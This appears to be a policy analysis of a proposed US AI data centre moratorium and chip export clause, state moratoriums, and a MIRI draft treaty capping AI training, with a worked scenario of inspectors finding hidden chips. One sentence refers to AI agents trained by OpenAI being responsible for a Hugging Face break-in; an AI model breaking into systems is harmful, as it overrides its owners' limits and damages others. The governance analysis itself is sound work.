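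Germany, where the EU AI Act applies, would probably fail a strict test. The Act neither requires government approval before a model's release nor makes companies share the wealth from AI. The European Commission also plans to support large computing clusters, which could break the condition on subsidies. A lenient Commerce Secretary could still accept the Act because it requires testing and lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal.

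Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI developers. That guidance would not count under the bill, even if every developer in the country followed it, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

A third country might have no AI law but protect unions, pay no subsidies and let towns reject data centres. It would meet more of the conditions on data centres than Germany does, but it would still fail because nobody there approves AI products. China may come closest to meeting the approval condition, because since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch.

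A strict reading of the clause would cut off almost every country from the hardware, while a lenient one would let the Commerce Department reward friendly governments. Either way, a foreign government would struggle to work out which law to pass, which weakens the clause as an incentive. A clause that required only safety tests for models trained with more than a stated amount of compute would be much easier to satisfy.

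### The case for a pause and the fear of relocation

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents the moratorium as a way to give democracy time to catch up with AI and the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The bill quotes two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. A US moratorium alone would not meet that condition, so the sponsors need something like the export clause.

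Purser argues that companies would build in countries with weaker environmental standards, and that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from hosting data centres. When Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, construction continued elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The comparison is imperfect because Singapore is tiny, has Johor next door and could not withhold chips from its neighbours. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a similar objection about China, saying that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

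### Would the data centres move?

The financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026 supports this objection. It compares the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. An American site is worth about $10 billion, and the model estimates how much of that it would lose:

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
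| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |

The time needed to obtain power therefore matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the UAE. Another year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. An 18-month delay would raise the average American project's time from approval to operation from 24 months to 42, the same as in Germany, the slowest country in the study.

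A moratorium with no end date would give companies a stronger reason to leave than any of these delays. But if they expected it to last only a year, many might wait. A one-year delay would reduce a site's value by about 5%, and in the model a 5% increase in revenue adds more than that. Some alternative locations are also slow or risky. A new data centre can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, and a prolonged war with Iran would put the UAE well behind the United States as a location.

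The model considers one data centre at a time, so it cannot show what would happen if a whole industry tried to leave. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute, China had 14%, and everyone else had roughly 11%. If American capacity would otherwise have doubled, countries outside China would have to add nearly seven times their existing capacity to replace the lost growth, which they could hardly do within a year or two. Even without an export ban, a moratorium would therefore probably slow the world's growth in compute for a while and move some construction abroad.

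### How much the export clause would change

Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and in the model, they cost about the same everywhere. That assumption would no longer hold under the export clause. A site in Finland that gets power a year sooner is worth little if its owner cannot buy chips for it. On paper, the clause is therefore a good answer to the fear that data centres would move abroad.

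Read strictly, the bill would stop Nvidia from selling chips for new data centres in the United States or almost any other country. The largest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so Congress would face enormous pressure to relent. The bill has no exception for existing chip licences, such as those for the Gulf states.

A lenient reading of the clause would let companies relocate again. If the Commerce Department accepted Germany's laws, for example, companies could build data centres there, and customers from countries that failed the test could rent the chips. The clause depends on where the hardware goes, whereas the November 2026 rule on remote access also depends on who uses it.

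The ban may also miss some foreign-made hardware. The bill takes its definition of "reexport" from existing export law, where the term applies to goods already under American control. Those goods include the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan, so the ban would almost certainly cover them. But the bill does not clearly extend American control to other foreign hardware, and a server maker might find memory, network equipment or weaker processors that the ban doesn't cover.

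The United States also has little practical control over AI chips that Chinese companies design and make. These could not replace American chips soon, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at only 1% to 4% of the American level in 2025 and expect no improvement in 2026. But every country that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have a reason to buy from Huawei as Huawei's production grew. Purser warns that long-lasting controls speed up efforts to find alternatives to American chips, and objects to using American leverage for labour and environmental rules that have little to do with AI safety.

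The clause could also turn allies against the controls. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to pass comparable laws or lose access to chips their own companies help make. The United States depends on all three for its chip supply, so they could retaliate.

### Prospects after the November elections

The Senate bill was still in committee in late August with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). The House bill began with nine cosponsors and had 20 by early November, according to Heffernan's hostile commentary, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

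They will have more support next time. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members called for Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on one of the two House committees that received the bill, also supports a moratorium. Republican senator Josh Hawley does too, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

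That is still far from enough. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats (American Journal News, 2026, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*), but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump supports building more data centres, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects another moratorium proposal but is unsure how much support it will gain (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Unless Trump changes his mind, a national moratorium is unlikely to become law before 2029.

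Narrower bills may be more likely to pass. The GRID Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would keep new data centres of at least 20 megawatts off the public grid to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. Officials could then not stop those sites by cutting off grid power.

### What state and local moratoriums have done

States and towns have gone further than Congress, mainly because of electricity bills, water use and noise. More than 100 communities had moratoriums by March 2026, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. In November voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states and backed restrictions in all but one, according to Edwards.

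New York introduced the first statewide moratorium in July. According to Linklaters (2026), the governor's order places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It is too early to measure the effect on construction, but the threshold, like the 75 megawatts in Texas's grid law, is too high to prevent large training runs. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it because of its effect on a $550 million redevelopment project, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

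Texas had the least success. During his re-election campaign in September, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on data centre approvals, but an automated system kept issuing construction permits for another month. The state later suspended permits for 17 data centres. After Abbott lost the election, his office told the state's environmental regulator to resume approvals (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). The regulator soon approved a $24 billion SpaceX data centre with its own gas-fired power plant.

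The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, which gives developers about two months to get permits before then. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has also promised to pause large projects on her first day, and legislators there are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Developers who lose a site in one of these states can take their chips to another state, because no state can restrict where Nvidia sells them.

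## How a draft treaty to cap AI training would be enforced

Developers can avoid a moratorium in one place by building somewhere else, so some researchers want a limit that applies everywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects such an AI, if built with current methods, to kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is willing to sign yet, and offer the treaty as a goal to work towards.

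### Limits on training, clusters and sales

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers had passed that limit before the draft appeared. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer must open its code and data to the treaty's technical body. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using existing models, but can add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to each.

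Under Article V, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their combined TPP is about 2% of the American threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues chose the number so that unmonitored chips would be too slow to matter. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% efficiency, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely.

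The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find, register and move its clusters. But its appendix allows for this taking up to two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100s, so many members would probably miss the deadline.

Article VI would require inspectors to track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and would halt production at any factory where they could not do so. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but buying chipmaking machines would require consent from the United States and China, because a country might build its own supply chain and then leave the treaty.

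Countries that did not join would normally be refused AI chips and the machines to make them. They would also need special permission for other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, which manufacturers still use in cars and household electronics. They could rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft suggests that members could later ban this. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its clusters and chipmaking machines.

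TSMC makes Taiwan indispensable to this system, but China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### An undeclared cluster in São Paulo

Suppose Brazil joins the treaty, and a company there hides 2,000 H100s in a warehouse in São Paulo. The chips would draw about 2 megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the chips would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

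**Suspicion.** A distributor's sales records show that it sold 2,000 chips to the company, but their serial numbers are missing from the register that Brazil updates every 90 days. A technician might also report the warehouse, since Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Japan, another member, makes a complaint. Article XI gives Brazil 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Brazilian police could search the warehouse and move the chips to a monitored site, which might end the dispute.

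If Brazil's answer is unconvincing, Japan can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Under Article X, the inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", whose only initial members are the United States and China. If both agree, Brazil has 24 hours to open the warehouse, and officials from other members may search vehicles leaving it. Brazil and Japan must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

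With five days for an explanation and one for access, an inspection would take six days to begin, plus the time the Council takes to decide. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% efficiency, the company could pass 10^24 FLOP in slightly less than six days. If Japan had credible information, it could save time by requesting the inspection immediately.

The inspectors could count the chips in an afternoon, and an undeclared cluster of this size breaks Article V even if it is switched off. The inspectors would need logs or the model itself to show that the company had also broken the training limit. The difference matters because, under Article II, unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", while hiding chips alone carries no such assumption.

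In response, the Council can order more monitoring, make Brazil surrender the chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on a data centre. These actions must be "necessary and proportionate" and, except in emergencies, come after milder measures such as sanctions. A member can take one without the Council's permission, but must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

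The procedure works much less well if the warehouse is in Texas or Sichuan, because the United States or China would then have to vote for an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even with that stronger rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft lets the United States and China each run their own verification and see everything the technical body collects, which would help them detect a violation but would not give inspectors access to the warehouse.

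### New chips, hidden chips and monitored chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work of enforcing such a treaty into three tasks and ask whether each would still be possible if violating the treaty took fewer chips.

Keeping new chips inside the monitored system depends on the small number of companies that make them. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories. If chips at a monitored site were misused, governments could cut off its power, which is a crude but reliable fallback. They would have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they would not know which site to cut off. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, governments would need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began, such as the 2,000 in São Paulo.

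Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they reviewed focused most on misuse at monitored sites. Only four set numerical limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last two columns of the table below convert limits on operations per second into numbers of H100 chips, counting each chip as 10^15 operations per second.

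| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

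The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, at 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in 29 days but would take 79 years to reach the higher one. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could therefore ignore small sites, but it would also permit far more capable models. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 was trained with only a fiftieth of the compute the higher limit allows.

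A fixed limit on training compute would allow increasingly capable AI over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that once took 27,000 H100s would take 1,000 after three years. Satellites can usually find 27,000 H100s but probably can't find 1,000. Lowering the limit to keep up would also make it apply to many more companies and buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because inspectors can still track new chips and watch known sites one at a time, though at greater cost.

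Scher and colleagues propose to slow this decline by banning research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Compliance checks would include interviews with researchers, and they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. This ban would probably be harder to enforce than the chip rules, since a new algorithm can be sent by email.

The ban also covers ways of training a model across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster even if they are far apart, but inspectors would have to discover that they are connected.

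Limits on training would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had already trained the agents responsible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model has been trained, governments must also control its use, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

### Immature technology and inspectors on site

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed conditions that would make verification harder, such as developers being able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

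The main difficulty is that an operator has to prove it followed the rules without revealing its models or its customers' data, and the data centre might belong to an army. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would add special hardware to the data centre's network to record short codes that identify the data passing through without revealing it. The operator would later send the data to a neutral data centre that the rival governments had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test whether the work was legal and release only the result.

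Network hardware to enforce the treaty might take only months to design and install, because older factories could make it while both governments watched. New functions inside the AI chips would take years. They would also be hard to trust, because a rival cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The cost of the network scheme at full scale is unknown.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. These include counters on each chip that measure its operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off switches. He relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the new chips to become common, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He expects chipmaking to become less concentrated between about 2032 and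 2036, after which governments would find it harder to make every manufacturer include these functions. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so secret work may be further ahead.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification argues that inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready to use. Under Article VII of the draft, chips that inspectors cannot verify must be switched off, so the treaty would not need to wait for better technology.

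Using inspectors instead of technology is a good way to enforce the treaty at known data centres, but it would require many people and interrupt computing. Keeping two American and two Chinese inspectors on duty around the clock at 1,000 data centres would take about 17,000 inspectors, each working 40 hours a week. By comparison, the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and its Bureau of Industry and Security has 11 export control officers abroad. The draft treaty would reduce the number of inspectors needed by requiring countries to concentrate their chips in fewer buildings.

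Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They would need logs, power readings or permission to rerun some of the work on their own machines, and each reveals more of the operator's secrets. Without technology that can check the work and keep those secrets safe, a treaty would have to either demand more access or shut down more lawful computing, and both would make it harder to get governments to sign.

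### Why a government would let inspectors in

Most countries' main reason to join the treaty would be access to chips, because a country that refused inspectors could not buy any. The United States offered the Gulf states much the same bargain. China would need a different reason, because it makes some of its own chips and has kept American ones out of its market. The United States would not need the treaty to obtain chips either, because it already controls most of the world's AI compute.

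If both governments feared superintelligence but suspected each other of building it in secret, inspections could make it safe for both to stop. Harack and colleagues point out that better ways of checking missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible. But the argument for inspections holds only if both governments want to stop. A government that expects to win the race, or doubts the danger, has little reason to admit a rival's inspectors.

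The draft tries to limit what inspectors could learn. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away from a monitored training run, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These limits would make the treaty easier to accept, but they would also make military sites the obvious place to cheat.

Countries other than the United States and China might object more to who makes the decisions. Those two could amend the treaty by themselves, while India or France could only make recommendations unless the two invited them onto the Council. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets another government disable their hardware remotely. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor.

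### Penalties for the two leading powers

The treaty's penalties could seriously hurt Brazil, but they are much weaker against the United States and China. Either country could block a finding against itself in the Executive Council. The draft also mentions an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where both have a veto.

The United States and China could still punish each other directly. The United States could withhold chips, and China could withhold rare earths, which it used in 2025 to get an American export control suspended. But both already use these measures in trade disputes, so threatening them again might add little deterrence.

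The most credible penalty for a violation is probably the end of the treaty. If China caught the United States training a banned model, it could resume its own training. That threat would deter a government that wanted the treaty to last, but not one that had decided it could win a race. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later said it would no longer observe the limits either, which left both countries freer to build missiles.

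Scher and colleagues also cite American airstrikes on Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. All were attacks on much weaker countries. Under the draft, members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but it would be reckless to rely on a nuclear-armed government to keep that promise while foreign missiles hit its data centres.

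A violation could also be quick. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The draft leaves the world's AI chips in working order so that people can keep using existing models, and Scher and colleagues accept that this shortens the warning time.

They suggest a faster penalty that is not part of the draft. Each power could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. But Ansari considers a switch that the other side could trust to be years away. China has already summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips could be disabled remotely, so it would be unlikely to welcome such a switch. They also suggest putting important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if their owner left the treaty.

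### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). That month, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though it said China's written account promised more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

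The next day, in a television interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". The second version is much narrower, because it could let AI choose targets once a person had started the operation.

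Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. So for now the agreement is an American official's description of a conversation. Bessent also said that competition over AI would continue and that the United States was tightening its chip restrictions.

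Even written rules for AI weapons would be hard to enforce. Harack and colleagues consider them among the hardest to verify, and expect only limited progress after five years of work, because armies will not let rivals examine the software in their weapons. The two governments could more easily start their new dialogue with data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that the governments confidentially exchange lists of their data centres' locations and capacities each year, well before they agree to any cap on training.
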